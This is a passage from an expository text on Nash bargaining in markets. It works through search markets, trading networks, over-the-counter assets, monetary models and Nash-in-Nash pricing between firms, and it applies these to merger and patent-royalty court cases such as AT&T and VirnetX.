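The price of 0.6 in the refilled market led to a dispute about what the competitive price is. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1985), in *Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining*, had studied such a market by modelling each pair's offers instead of applying Nash's rule directly. They also found that the price depends on the relative numbers of buyers and sellers and need not approach the competitive price as the loss from waiting approaches zero. The gap therefore does not depend on assuming Nash's axioms.

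This conclusion depends on measuring supply and demand by the traders present at any moment. In the two-part *Bargaining and Competition* (1986), the economist Douglas Gale argued for counting the traders who arrive instead. In the example, 100 buyers and 100 sellers leave in each period, so 100 of each have to arrive to replace them. At any price between 0 and 1, all the new buyers want to buy and all the new sellers want to sell, so every such price, including 0.6, is competitive for the arrivals. The other 50 buyers are a queue of constant length.

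Counting arrivals makes more sense in a market that refills, because the length of the queue can depend on the price. Suppose 100 more buyers, each willing to pay up to 0.5, could enter in each period and do so whenever they expect to gain. If the price were 0.4, 200 buyers would arrive for every 100 sellers and the queue would grow. The ratio $S/B$ would then fall and the price would rise until the extra buyers no longer expected to gain by entering. A lasting price must therefore be at least 0.5, which is also the lowest competitive price for the arrivals.

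In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, though, by counting arrivals we can learn only that the price is between 0 and 1. To get 0.6, we also need the number of traders waiting and a model of bargaining.

*Sequential Bargaining as a Noncooperative Foundation for Walrasian Equilibrium* (McLennan and Sonnenschein, 1991) proves a result like Gale's under weaker assumptions. In a steady state, traders end up with the goods that competition would give to the constant flow of new arrivals. The paper also shows that the result depends on traders being unable to observe their partners' past behavior. That assumption is plausible in an anonymous market, but less so in an industry where a few firms deal with each other for years.

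### One seller and two unlike buyers

Osborne and Rubinstein also found a small market in which applying Nash's rule to each meeting gives no answer. Suppose the 4-and-10 example also has a rival buyer who would pay up to 8. The seller meets one of the two buyers at random in each period, and everyone is very patient.

First, suppose the seller would reach an agreement with either buyer. Each buyer then fears that the other will get the good in the next period, which raises the price for both. Let the surplus be $h$ with the keener buyer and $l$ with the rival, and let $g_h$ and $g_l$ be what the seller would gain from each. The seller expects to gain $V_s = (g_h + g_l)/2$, and each buyer has a one-half chance of trading. As $\delta$ approaches 1, Nash's rule requires

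$$g_h - V_s = (h - g_h) - \frac{h - g_h}{2}, \qquad g_l - V_s = (l - g_l) - \frac{l - g_l}{2}.$$

The solution is $g_h = (2h + l)/3$ and $g_l = (h + 2l)/3$. With $h = 6$ and $l = 4$, the keener buyer pays 9.33 and the rival pays 8.67. But the good is worth only 8 to the rival, so the rival would refuse.

Next, suppose that the seller agrees only with the keener buyer. The rival then has no effect, and the price is 7. But when the seller meets the rival, both would benefit from a sale at, say, 7.50, so they would agree too. Nor can the seller agree only with the rival, because the keener buyer could always offer more. So no set of prices is consistent with Nash's rule in every meeting. If everyone is patient enough, the same problem arises whenever $l$ is less than $h$ but more than half of it. If the rival would pay only 6, however, there is an equilibrium, with a price of 7.

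The contradiction comes from assuming that the same pair either always agrees or never does. In Abreu and Manea's model, the seller can choose at random whom to approach, and a consistent answer exists if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. In our example with $\delta = 0.99$, their equations imply that the seller approaches the rival about 1% of the time and sells at about 7.96 on average. This small risk of losing the good raises the keener buyer's price from 7 to nearly 8. As everyone becomes more patient, the price tends to 8, as the outside-option principle predicts.

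If behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, their model allows any price from 7 to 10, but the range is narrower when the meetings are random. Abreu and Manea prove that a very patient seller then does at least as well as if it sold at 7.50, and they construct equilibria in which its payoff is equivalent to a price of only about 7.84. So competition may not guarantee the seller even the 8 that the rival would pay.

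In the special case where the two buyers are identical, both willing to pay up to 10, and the seller meets them at random, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1990 that a very patient seller always gets close to 10. If the seller chooses which buyer to meet, the price can again be anywhere from 7 to 10. Competition between two buyers can therefore be much weaker when the seller can keep returning to the same one, because the buyers may expect the seller to do so.

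*Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs 2019) offers a more general solution to the circularity. In its model of a market with a steady flow of traders, groups form and divide their gains, and each trader's alternatives depend on what other groups would offer. As the losses from delay shrink to zero, the outcome approaches a generalized Nash solution that always gives a unique prediction. The traders also form a hierarchy in which an economic shock near the top changes the alternatives of traders lower down, but a shock lower down does not affect those at the top.

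### Who can trade with whom

So far, any buyer could meet any seller. In practice, a firm may know only a few suppliers or have the equipment to use only some suppliers' products. Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, model such markets as networks in which a buyer and a seller can trade only if they are linked.

An outcome is stable if no linked buyer and seller could both do better by trading with each other than they do under that outcome. Stability often leaves a wide range of prices. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan stand in a line, and each can trade only with a neighbour. Ann and Carol are buyers who would pay up to 10, and Bob and Dan are sellers who would accept as little as 4. Ann buys from Bob, and Carol buys from Dan. Any pair of prices between 4 and 10 is stable as long as Bob's price is at least as high as Dan's, since otherwise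 Bob and Carol would prefer to trade with each other.

An older solution, the balanced outcome, applies Nash's rule to each pair and uses the best offer a trader could make elsewhere as the disagreement payoff. If Carol gains $x$ from Dan, Bob could win her over by leaving her just above $x$, so his alternative is worth $6 - x$. Ann has no alternative. By symmetry, Bob also gains $x$, so

$$x = (6 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(6 - (6 - x)\big),$$

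which gives $x = 4$. Ann therefore pays 8 and Carol pays 6. The traders in the middle do better than those at the ends.

Rong and Tang object that Bob's threat to leave is not credible. If Bob and Ann stopped trading permanently, Bob and Dan would compete for Carol, the only buyer either could still reach. The price would fall to 4 and Bob would gain nothing. Ann would gain nothing either, so Nash's rule gives Bob and Ann 3 each, at a price of 7. The same argument applies to Carol and Dan, so both pairs trade at 7.

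Rong and Tang call disagreement payoffs credible if the two parties would receive them in some stable outcome of the market with the link between them removed. These are payoffs after a permanent breakdown, rather than offers that a party might use to end the talks. A credible bargaining solution must be stable, and each price in it must be the Nash price for some pair of credible disagreement payoffs. Rong and Tang prove that such a solution always exists. One example gives everyone the average of their best and worst stable payoffs.

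Their rule does not require Nash bargaining in the market that remains after a breakdown. To see why, suppose one seller faces two buyers who would each pay 10. The only stable price is 10, because at any lower price the buyer without the good would offer more. If the talks with one buyer failed and the seller then split the surplus equally with the other, it would gain 3. Using this as the disagreement payoff gives a first price of

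$$4 + 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 3) = 8.50,$$

which is unstable. Rong and Tang avoid the problem by letting the parties expect any stable price after a breakdown, including 10. The cost is that their theory can leave several possible answers, and the two parties must somehow expect the same one.

When every trade creates the same surplus, a credible solution requires an equal split only between pairs whose link is essential. A link is essential if every matching with the largest total surplus includes it. In the line, both trading links are essential. If Ann can also trade with Dan, the line becomes a square and no link is essential. Every price from 4 to 10 is then a credible solution, provided both pairs trade at the same price.

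Böhm-Bawerk's horse market shows that Nash's rule may add little when traders have many alternatives. In his full market, where anyone can trade with anyone, the stable prices are the competitive ones, from £21 to £21 10s. Any of the five successful buyers could buy from any of the five successful sellers without changing the total surplus, so no link is essential. Rong and Tang's results therefore allow every price in that range. For Böhm-Bawerk's isolated pair, whose link is essential, Nash's rule gives a price of £20.

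### Assets that trade over the counter

Investors trade many bonds and other assets over the counter, which means they look for a trading partner and negotiate instead of using a central exchange. In *Over-the-Counter Markets*, Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen (2005) use weighted Nash bargaining to show how the time spent searching affects the price.

Suppose an asset pays 1 a year forever and the interest rate $r$ is 5%. The asset is worth 20 to somebody who can always enjoy the full payment. Occasionally, holding the asset starts to cost an owner $c$ a year, perhaps because the owner urgently needs cash. The owner would then like to sell to an investor without this problem, but finding one takes time.

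Let $R_s$ be the seller's reservation price, $R_b$ the buyer's, and $D$ the difference between them. Investors start to need cash at a rate $\lambda_d$ and recover at a rate $\lambda_u$. Sellers find buyers at a rate $\alpha_s$, buyers find sellers at a rate $\alpha_b$, and the seller's bargaining weight is $a$. The reservation prices satisfy

$$rR_s = 1 - c + (\lambda_u + a\alpha_s)D, \qquad rR_b = 1 - \big(\lambda_d + (1-a)\alpha_b\big)D.$$

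A seller who keeps the asset receives $1-c$ a year. The seller may also recover, which makes the asset worth $D$ more to it, or meet another buyer and gain $aD$. A buyer who acquires the asset receives 1 a year but may later need cash, and gives up the chance of gaining $(1-a)D$ from another seller. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$D = \frac{c}{r + \lambda_u + \lambda_d + a\alpha_s + (1-a)\alpha_b}.$$

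The Nash price is $R_b - (1-a)D$, or

$$\frac{1}{r} - \frac{D}{r}\Big(\lambda_d + (1-a)(r + \alpha_b)\Big).$$

For example, suppose the holding cost is 0.50 a year, an investor needs cash about once every two years, and the need lasts six months on average. A seller takes about a week to find a buyer, while a buyer takes about ten weeks to find a seller. If search took no time, the price would be 20, because there are more investors without the holding cost than units of the asset. With equal bargaining weights, the price is about 18.99, so a week's delay for sellers can lower it by 5%. Changing the weights can have a larger effect, since the price rises to 19.65 if the seller's weight is 0.8 and falls to 17.26 if it is 0.2.

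If investors meet ten times as easily, the price in this example rises to about 19.85, much closer to the competitive price. In Osborne and Rubinstein's refilled market, the price did not approach the competitive one because the ratio of sellers to buyers stayed fixed as traders came to lose less from delay. Here, faster meetings also leave fewer sellers waiting, and the number of waiting buyers per seller rises from 10 to about 80. The formula $B/(B+S)$ would also approach 1 if $S/B$ fell towards 0. So whether bargaining leads to the competitive price depends partly on whether the scarcer side of the market disappears as trade speeds up.

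Duffie and colleagues also add dealers, who buy at one price and sell at a higher one. The gap between these prices is narrower if investors can easily find each other or reach several dealers, because they have better alternatives when they negotiate. But if there is only one dealer, making the dealer easier to reach widens the gap, because investors become less willing to spend time looking for one another, which strengthens the dealer's bargaining position.

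### How the bargaining rule changes the value of money

In these markets, buyers could always pay the agreed price. Lagos and Wright (2005), in *A Unified Framework for Monetary Theory and Policy Analysis*, study buyers who must decide how much money to carry before they meet a seller. The two are strangers, so the seller will not give credit. Sellers accept money because they can spend it later in a competitive market.

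We can illustrate the effect with the earlier example in which $q$ units are worth $12q - q^2$ to the buyer and cost the seller 4 each. If the buyer has plenty of money, the two trade 4 units for 24 under Nash's rule, and each gains 8. If the buyer brings a smaller amount $m$, the buyer spends it all, and the quantity maximizes

$$(12q - q^2 - m)(m - 4q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m(16 - 2q) = 12q(8 - q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 6q.$$

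The buyer therefore pays 6 per unit and gains $6q - q^2$, which is largest at 3 units. A buyer who brings 18 buys 3 units and gains 9, while one who brings 24 buys 4 units and gains 8. Even if carrying money costs nothing, the buyer is better off arriving with too little to buy the efficient quantity. The price and quantity are the same as when the two parties bargain over a unit price and the buyer decides how much to order.

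Aruoba, Rocheteau and Waller (2007), in *Bargaining and the Value of Money*, compared Nash's rule with other bargaining rules in a model of this kind. They found that people trade too little under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, whatever the central bank does. Under the equal-gains rule, neither party loses when more agreements become possible, so a buyer has no reason to bring too little money if holding it is free. A central bank can make it free by having prices fall just fast enough to compensate people for holding money, a policy known as the Friedman rule.

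The table shows what each rule implies in our example when money is free to carry.

| Rule | Money the buyer brings | Units traded | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 18 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | about 19.50 | about 3.24 | about 8.90 | about 15.40 |
| Equal gains | 24 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The first column measures money by what it can buy in the competitive market. If the number of banknotes is fixed and every buyer wants to carry money worth 18 instead of 24, each note must buy a quarter less in that market. Two economies with the same goods, tastes and banknotes can therefore have different price levels just because people bargain differently.

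The bargaining rule also affects how much harm inflation does. Suppose inflation makes each unit of money cost the buyer 0.10 to carry to the meeting. Under Nash's rule, the buyer chooses $q$ to maximize $6q - q^2 - 0.6q$, so trade falls from 3 units to 2.70 and the joint gain falls by 0.69. Under equal gains, trade falls by more, from 4 units to about 3.56, but the joint gain falls by only 0.20, because the lost units are worth little more to the buyer than they cost to make. Trade under Nash's rule was already too low, so the gap between value and cost is larger for the units lost there.

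Lagos and Wright estimated that reducing inflation from 10% to zero would be worth as much to people as a 3–5% increase in consumption, which is much higher than earlier estimates. Some of that difference comes from their use of Nash's rule, under which a buyer pays the whole cost of carrying money but shares the benefit with the seller.

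## How do economists and courts treat prices negotiated between firms?

Firms usually negotiate with several partners at once. A supermarket bargains with the makers of competing coffee brands, and a health insurer bargains with most of the hospitals in a city. The value of each deal depends on the others, so we can't find its price by looking only at the two firms making it.

Most economists who study prices negotiated between firms use the Nash-in-Nash model, which Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky proposed in 1988. In this model, each pair of firms agrees on its Nash bargaining price, taking all the other pairs' agreements as given. *Structural empirical analysis of contracting in vertical markets* (Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu, 2021) surveys the model's use for supermarket goods, television channels, hospital care and medicines.

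Let $\Delta_b$ be the amount that one deal adds to the buyer's profit, before any payment, when all the other deals are in place. Let $\Delta_s$ be the amount it adds to the supplier's profit, which is negative if the goods cost something to make. If the supplier's bargaining weight is $a$, the two firms choose the payment $p$ that maximizes

$$(\Delta_s + p)^{a}\,(\Delta_b - p)^{1-a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = a\,\Delta_b - (1-a)\,\Delta_s.$$

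Suppose a retailer can stock goods from two suppliers, and the goods cost nothing to supply. Before paying the suppliers, the retailer earns 10 with both suppliers' goods, 6 with one supplier's and 0 with neither. If talks with one supplier fail, the retailer still has the other, so each deal adds only 4 to these earnings. With equal bargaining weights, the two sides of each deal split that 4 evenly, so each supplier receives 2 and the retailer keeps 6.

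If the suppliers merge and negotiate together, the retailer gets nothing if the talks fail. The deal is therefore worth 10, and the merged supplier receives 5. The total payment rises from 4 to 5, even though the goods, costs and bargaining weights haven't changed.

More generally, if the retailer earns $V_1$ with one supplier and $V_2$ with both, it pays a total of $V_2 - V_1$ to separate suppliers and $V_2/2$ to a merged one. A merger raises the total if the goods are substitutes, meaning that $V_1$ is more than half of $V_2$. If the retailer earned 2 with one supplier and 10 with both, the separate suppliers would receive 4 each, and a merger would reduce the total from 8 to 5.

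### When alternating offers lead to these prices

One justification for Nash-in-Nash assumes that a firm sends a different representative to each negotiation and that these representatives cannot talk to one another, so each must take the other deals as given. Few firms would choose to bargain this way, but Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2019), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, show that firms can reach the same prices when they coordinate all their negotiations.

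Their game extends Rubinstein's alternating offers to many firms. In one round, every buyer makes private offers to all the suppliers it has not yet agreed with, and in the next, the suppliers make offers. Each deal is a single lump-sum payment. At the end of each round, every firm learns what the others offered and accepted. Until then, a firm that receives a surprising offer assumes that the offers it cannot see are the ones it expected.

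Suppose the retailer and its two suppliers all value a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain today. The retailer then offers each supplier about 1.89, and each supplier asks for about 2.11 on its turn. Both figures approach 2 as the rounds become shorter.

The retailer has no reason to refuse either supplier's offer. If it refuses one and settles a round later, it saves 0.40 in payments but loses 0.40 because it goes a round without goods that add 4 to its profit. If it refuses both, it saves 0.80 but loses 1 because it has nothing to sell for a round.

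This reasoning works if any group of deals is worth at least as much to a firm as the sum of what each deal adds when the others are in place. Here the two deals meet this condition because they are worth 10 together and add 4 each. Substitutes generally meet it, but goods that are useless without each other do not. If a carmaker needs parts from three suppliers and earns 10 with all three and 0 otherwise, each deal adds 10 and each supplier should receive 5. The carmaker would have to pay 15 to earn 10, so it would refuse. With two essential suppliers, the payments total exactly 10, and Collard-Wexler and colleagues show that alternating offers can still lead to those payments.

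If the firms always agree without delay, no other prices are possible when the rounds are very short. But firms may delay when deals harm outsiders. Suppose there are two separate pairs of firms, and a deal is worth 1 to each partner but costs each firm in the other pair 10. A pair may refuse to sign because it expects the other pair would then sign too.

Collard-Wexler and colleagues' result also requires that the set of trading partners is fixed and that payments do not affect how much the firms sell. Many studies apply Nash-in-Nash to contracts with a unit price, which the result does not directly cover because a retailer may pass that price on to its customers.

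### What happens to the other deals when one fails

Under Nash-in-Nash, a firm whose talks fail cannot find a new partner or reopen its other contracts. Lee and colleagues give an example of the odd results this can produce. Suppose two manufacturers make identical goods, and a retailer would earn 10 from selling either manufacturer's goods or both. In one Nash-in-Nash equilibrium, the retailer buys from only one manufacturer and pays it 5. The other would supply the same goods for 1, but the retailer cannot switch under the model's assumptions.

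In 2019, Kate Ho and Robin Lee proposed a fix that lets a firm threaten to replace its partner. Suppose a retailer has room for one product and would earn 10 from it, so the Nash price is 5. If the retailer could earn 8 from a rival product that its maker would supply for almost nothing, the original supplier must leave the retailer with 8, and the price falls to 2. If the rival product would earn only 4, the price stays at 5 by the outside-option principle, because the retailer already keeps 5.

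Another repair lets firms renegotiate their remaining contracts after a breakdown. In the original example, suppose that talks with one supplier fail. The retailer and the remaining supplier then bargain afresh over the 6 they can still earn, and the retailer gets 3. Under Nash-in-Nash, it would have kept paying that supplier 2 and been left with 4. Since a breakdown now hurts the retailer more, each supplier can demand more:

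$$p = (10 - 2p) - 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac{7}{3} \approx 2.33.$$

This division is the Shapley value, which pays each firm the average of what it adds, taken over all the orders in which the firms could join. In 2014, Catherine de Fontenay and Joshua Gans derived it from bargaining over contracts whose terms depend on which agreements remain in force.

| Retailer's profit with two, one and no suppliers | Total payment if other deals stand | Total payment if other deals reopen | Total payment to a merged supplier |
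|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 (identical goods) | 0 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 10, 6, 0 | 4 | 4.67 | 5 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 10, 0, 0 (both essential) | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |

The choice between these assumptions can matter a great deal in a merger case. In the original example, Nash-in-Nash predicts that the merger will raise the total payment by 25%, but the increase is only about 7% if the other deals can reopen. A weakness of allowing deals to reopen is that the makers of identical goods get 1.67 each when both have contracts, while we would expect competition to leave them with nothing.

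### An experiment with entrepreneurs and investors

In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026) tested Nash-in-Nash in an experiment with 290 people. Participants playing entrepreneurs offered investors a share of a start-up in return for money. The start-up had a 20% chance of being worth 11 times the investment, and otherwise was worth only the amount invested. With an investment of 200, it was therefore worth 600 on average.

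With one investor, a deal creates an expected surplus of 400 after subtracting the 200 the investor could have kept. Under Nash's rule with equal weights, the investor gets the 200 back plus half of the surplus, or 400 in total. The entrepreneur keeps the remaining 200, a third of the company. With two investors who have 100 each, Nash-in-Nash predicts that the entrepreneur will keep about 47%, because the entrepreneur would still have one investor's money if talks with the other failed.

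Contrary to the prediction, entrepreneurs kept a smaller share with two investors than with one. When the start-up raised the full 200, they kept an average of 43% with one investor and 35% with two. In other sessions, entrepreneurs had an alternative worth 160 if all the talks failed. The predicted shares were about 47% with one investor and 57% with two, but entrepreneurs kept 48% and 34%. However, entrepreneurs with two investors were much less likely to end up with no money.

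Equal bargaining weights fitted poorly in both settings. With one investor, the mean squared error fell from 0.055 to 0.040 when Kagan and colleagues estimated the weights, and the best weight for the investor was 0.355. With two investors, the error fell from 0.102 to 0.066, but only if the investors had all the bargaining power. That much power is hard to believe, because they assigned the roles at random.

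They then changed the disagreement point by assuming that if talks with one investor failed, talks with the other would fail too. The error fell further, to 0.045, and the investors' estimated weight was a more plausible 0.46. This assumption may describe how people bargained, but it was false about what happened when talks failed, since entrepreneurs signed with only one of the two investors in more than a fifth of cases.

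Entrepreneurs did better when they could replace one investor with another. In extra sessions, each of the two investors could fund the whole start-up alone. Entrepreneurs without an alternative kept about 56% when they got all their funding from one investor.

### Estimating the bargaining weights

Economists who apply these models to real firms have to estimate the bargaining weights. If they know the price, the supplier's cost and how much buyers would purchase at each price, they can calculate the weight that would produce the observed price. They cannot do this if the cost is unknown. For example, if a buyer pays 7 for a good that is worth 10 to them, the supplier might have a cost of 4 and a weight of one half, or a cost of 6 and a weight of one quarter.

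We can tell these cases apart if the buyer's value changes and the weight does not. If the value rises to 12, the price rises to 8 in the first case but only to 7.50 in the second.

Gregory Crawford and colleagues used such changes in a 2018 study of American television channels, which charge cable and satellite companies a monthly fee per subscriber. A channel also earns advertising revenue from each subscriber, which has the same effect as a lower cost. If the fee fell by a dollar for every extra dollar of advertising revenue, the cable company would have all the bargaining power. The less the fee falls, the more bargaining power the channel has.

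Sports channels charge much higher fees than other channels that people watch for just as long. Either sports channels are better at bargaining or viewers value an hour of sport more, and data on fees and viewing times alone are not enough to tell which. Crawford and colleagues assumed that all the channels had the same bargaining weight, so in their model the difference comes from viewers' tastes.

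The estimated weight also depends on when the buyer sets its own prices. In the earlier example of a shop that sells $q$ units at $12 - q$ each, the seller's cost is 4, the Nash unit price with equal weights is 6, and the shop charges its customers 9. That calculation assumes that the shop adjusts its price to the negotiated unit price. If both firms instead treat the shop's price as fixed while they bargain, the same observed prices of 6 and 9 imply that the seller's weight is 0.4 rather than 0.5, because the seller gets 2 of the 5 that each unit earns the two firms. Lee and colleagues note that economists often choose the fixed-price assumption partly because it simplifies the calculations.

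Despite these problems, bargaining models can fit some markets much better than older models in which suppliers name their prices. In several medical markets, demand responds so little to price that a supplier free to name its price would charge far more than buyers pay. The older models can explain the observed prices only if the suppliers' costs are negative.

### Stents and hospital care

Grennan (2013), in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, found that hospitals pay very different prices for the same coronary stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery. For one leading model in September 2005, hospitals at the top of the middle half of the price range paid $310 more per stent than hospitals at the bottom of that half, a difference worth about $300,000 a year to a typical hospital.

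The data come from a survey that recorded each stent's monthly price and quantity at each hospital. Grennan used doctors' choices to estimate how easily they would switch from one stent to another. A hospital's gain from a deal is how much its doctors and patients benefit from having that stent in addition to the others, given the prices already agreed for the others. The manufacturer's gain is its profit on the stents it sells to that hospital. Grennan then found the bargaining weight that would produce the negotiated price.

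A follow-up paper, *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (Grennan, 2014), attributed 79% of the variation in what hospitals paid for the same stent to differences in bargaining ability. This revives an idea that economists used before Nash, but in a form they can test. Grennan found that bargaining ability depended heavily on the firm and changed over time in a way that suggested learning. Some of the 79% may come from errors in the disagreement payoffs.

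Grennan also used the model to examine what would happen if hospitals paid more similar prices, as they might if they bought as a group or published what they paid. In the model, more uniform prices hurt hospitals by weakening competition between manufacturers. A manufacturer that can charge each hospital a different price can offer a discount where doctors might switch to its stent, without giving the same discount to hospitals whose doctors already prefer it.

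In 2015, Gautam Gowrisankaran, Aviv Nevo and Robert Town applied a similar model to a proposed merger of hospitals in northern Virginia. They estimated that the merger would have raised the merging hospitals' average price by 3.1%. They also found that requiring the hospitals to negotiate separately would not prevent the increase. Each hospital's negotiators would still know that if talks with an insurer failed, some patients would go to the other hospital and the hospitals' shared owner would keep the revenue.

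Better alternatives can also reduce what a buyer pays. After the patent on Keurig's coffee pods expired in 2012, American retailers began to sell their own brands of pods. Paul Ellickson, Pianpian Kong and Mitchell Lovett estimated in 2018 that about a fifth of what retailers gained from these brands came from lower wholesale prices for the other brands they stocked.

### Exporters and importers

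International trade provides a broader test, because many firms buy specialized parts from a few foreign suppliers and cannot easily switch. *Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade* (Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues, 2022) applied Nash-in-Nash to the prices American importers pay, using customs records from 1992 to 2016 matched with data on the firms at both ends of each transaction.

In one model of bargaining between exporters and importers, an exporter can charge more if it supplies a large share of what the importer buys. An importer can pay less if it buys a large share of the exporter's output, because the exporter's costs rise with quantity. Producing 1% more is estimated to raise the cost of an additional unit by about 1.3%. An importer that buys most of a supplier's output can therefore push the price below the cost of the last unit and still leave the supplier a profit on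 the whole order.

The data support both predictions. Prices rise with the exporter's share of the importer's purchases and fall with the importer's share of the exporter's sales. Importers' average bargaining weight is 0.76, where 1 would mean they had all the power. Buyers were also usually the stronger side in Demirer and Rubens's coal study.

Alviarez and colleagues then used the model to predict how prices would change after a tariff. When the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, most foreign suppliers barely lowered their prices, contrary to what standard theory predicts for such a large buyer. Bargaining offers a possible explanation. A tariff makes the importer buy less, which pushes the price down by lowering the exporter's costs but pushes it up by making the importer a less important customer. The model predicted actual price changes better than standard models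 in which only one side has market power. This is stronger evidence for a bargaining model than fitting the prices already used to estimate its weights.

### The AT&T case

American regulators and judges had accepted bargaining models before *United States v. AT&T* in 2018. The Federal Communications Commission used one to assess the merger of Comcast and NBC, and in a 2015 case about hockey broadcasts, Judge Shira Scheindlin relied heavily on work by Crawford and Yurukoglu that uses Nash-in-Nash. *AT&T* was a much harder test because the government's prediction of higher prices depended largely on such a model.

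AT&T, which owned the satellite television company DirecTV, wanted to buy Time Warner, whose Turner division owned channels such as CNN and TNT. The government sued to stop the merger. According to Lee and colleagues, American authorities had not gone to court over a merger between a supplier and its customer in 40 years.

The government's expert, the economist Carl Shapiro, argued that the merger would improve Turner's disagreement payoff. If Turner and a rival distributor failed to agree, the rival's customers would lose Turner's channels and some would switch to DirecTV. Before the merger, Turner gained nothing from those customers, but afterwards its owner would. Suppose that the channels are worth 10 to the rival, cost nothing to supply and sell for 5. If a blackout would bring DirecTV an extra profit of 2, the price becomes

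$$2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 2) = 6.$$

The price rises by half of what AT&T would gain from a blackout. That gain depends on how many customers would leave the rival, how many of them would choose AT&T, and how much profit each would bring. Shapiro used this model to predict that rival distributors would pay about $587 million a year more for Turner's channels. After allowing for savings at AT&T, he expected the average television bill to rise by 27 cents a month.

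In June 2018, Judge Richard Leon rejected this prediction and allowed the merger. He doubted its inputs, especially the estimate of how many customers a rival would lose in a long blackout. He also gave weight to evidence from earlier mergers between channels and distributors, where AT&T's expert, Dennis Carlton, had found no significant increase in prices. Executives testified that they did not consider a sister company's profits when they negotiated. Leon also thought Turner would lose too much money in a long blackout for the threat to be credible.

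Turner had also changed the disagreement point. Soon after the government sued, Turner promised about 1,000 distributors that for seven years they could take any dispute over fees to arbitration, and that it would not withdraw its channels in the meantime. If talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. AT&T would then have no blackout to profit from, but Shapiro did not include the promise in his model.

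The appeals court upheld the decision in February 2019 without rejecting Nash's theory. It held that Leon could reasonably find the government had not shown that the theory predicted higher prices in this market, particularly after the arbitration offer.

Some economists thought Leon had misunderstood how bargaining works. A group of 27 antitrust scholars told the appeals court that a blackout can affect the price even if it never happens, because each side compares the deal with what it would get without a deal. They were right, but the length of the blackout still matters. If the parties settle because delay is costly, the relevant payoffs are what they earn during a temporary dispute, when few customers would have time to switch. Shapiro's estimates relied on the much larger losses from a long blackout.

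There is also evidence against the executives' testimony. Crawford and colleagues found that when a regional sports channel and a distributor had the same owner, the channel took full account of the distributor's profits in deciding whether to supply rival distributors. They also found that mergers between channels and distributors benefited consumers on average, because the combined firms had less reason to add two margins to the price. They estimated that consumers would be worse off in markets where they predicted a rival would lose access to the channel, but those estimates were imprecise.

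In a 2022 paper, Carlton and colleagues examined prices after the merger and found no sign of the increase the government had predicted. This supports the decision to allow the merger, but Carlton had been AT&T's expert. The arbitration promise was also in force, so we cannot tell from the later prices whether Shapiro's model would have been right without it.

### The VirnetX case

Patent courts often have to set a price for a deal that never took place. Under American law, a firm that uses a patent without permission owes at least a reasonable royalty. Courts often estimate this royalty by asking what the two sides would have agreed to if they had negotiated when the infringement began. Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2022) point out in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* that this seems a natural use for Nash's solution.

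In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), VirnetX claimed that Apple's FaceTime video calls infringed its patents. Its expert, Roy Weinstein, estimated the extra profit that Apple earned from FaceTime. He first divided this profit equally, citing Nash, then reduced VirnetX's share to 45% because it was in a weaker position than Apple. A jury awarded VirnetX about $368 million.

The appeals court for patent cases set the award aside, partly because of this calculation. It reasoned that Nash's theorem shows what follows from certain assumptions but not where they hold, so anyone using it in court must first show that the assumptions fit the case. Weinstein had not done so, and the court held that adjusting the split from 50% to 45% could not fix an unjustified starting point. It compared his method to a rule of thumb it had rejected in 2011, which gave patent owners 25% of the profit.

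The court was right that Nash's theorem does not justify an equal split of profits in every patent case. Equal shares depend on the symmetry axiom, and they apply only to the gain over the disagreement payoffs, which are what each side would get without a deal. Suppose that a product earns 10 with the patented feature and would earn 6 with the best alternative design. If the owner has no other use for the patent, Nash's rule with equal weights gives a royalty of 2, half of the gain of 4, rather than 5. The facts of the case affect the royalty mainly through the disagreement payoffs, so an expert who starts from half of the total profit has skipped the most important step, estimating those payoffs.

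Kryskowski and Kryskowski argue that courts could make more use of the solution if experts also tied the bargaining weight to the facts. They suggest rating each side's strength on factors such as its market share, the number of competing patent owners and the remaining life of the patent. An expert would average each side's rating of itself with the other side's rating of it, then convert the results into a weight. They acknowledge that the ratings can be "somewhat arbitrary".

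Their method does require an expert to explain why the weight is not one half, but no bargaining theory implies that a firm with twice the market share should get twice the surplus. Using some of the suggested facts to set the weight could also count the same advantage twice. For example, a patent owner's ability to license its invention to many other firms is already a reason to raise its disagreement payoff or give it an outside option, and a larger weight would raise the royalty again. A court would have a firmer basis for the weight if it could estimate it from comparable licences, as economists estimate weights from prices, costs and demand.

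## Do people settle on the Nash price in experiments and real markets?

Economists who apply Nash's solution to hospital or television channel prices usually estimate the bargaining weights from the same prices they want to explain. Testing the solution requires predicting a price in advance, and that prediction depends on both parties' utilities, which nobody can observe directly. If a seller with a reservation price of 4 and a buyer with one of 10 settle on 6 instead of the midpoint, 7, Nash's solution may have failed, or the seller may just be risk-averse.

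We would also learn little from a price of 7. If both parties care only about how much money they make on average, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all predict 7, and so does a habit of splitting things in half. A useful experiment needs a situation in which these explanations predict different prices.

Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, argues that theories like Nash's were unusually hard to test outside the laboratory because people's attitudes to risk were hidden. Experimenters can either measure each person's attitude to risk or design the bargaining so that such attitudes make no difference.

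### Testing the axioms separately

In an early experiment, reported in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on 60 male undergraduates, who bargained in pairs across a table. They treated money as if it were utility.

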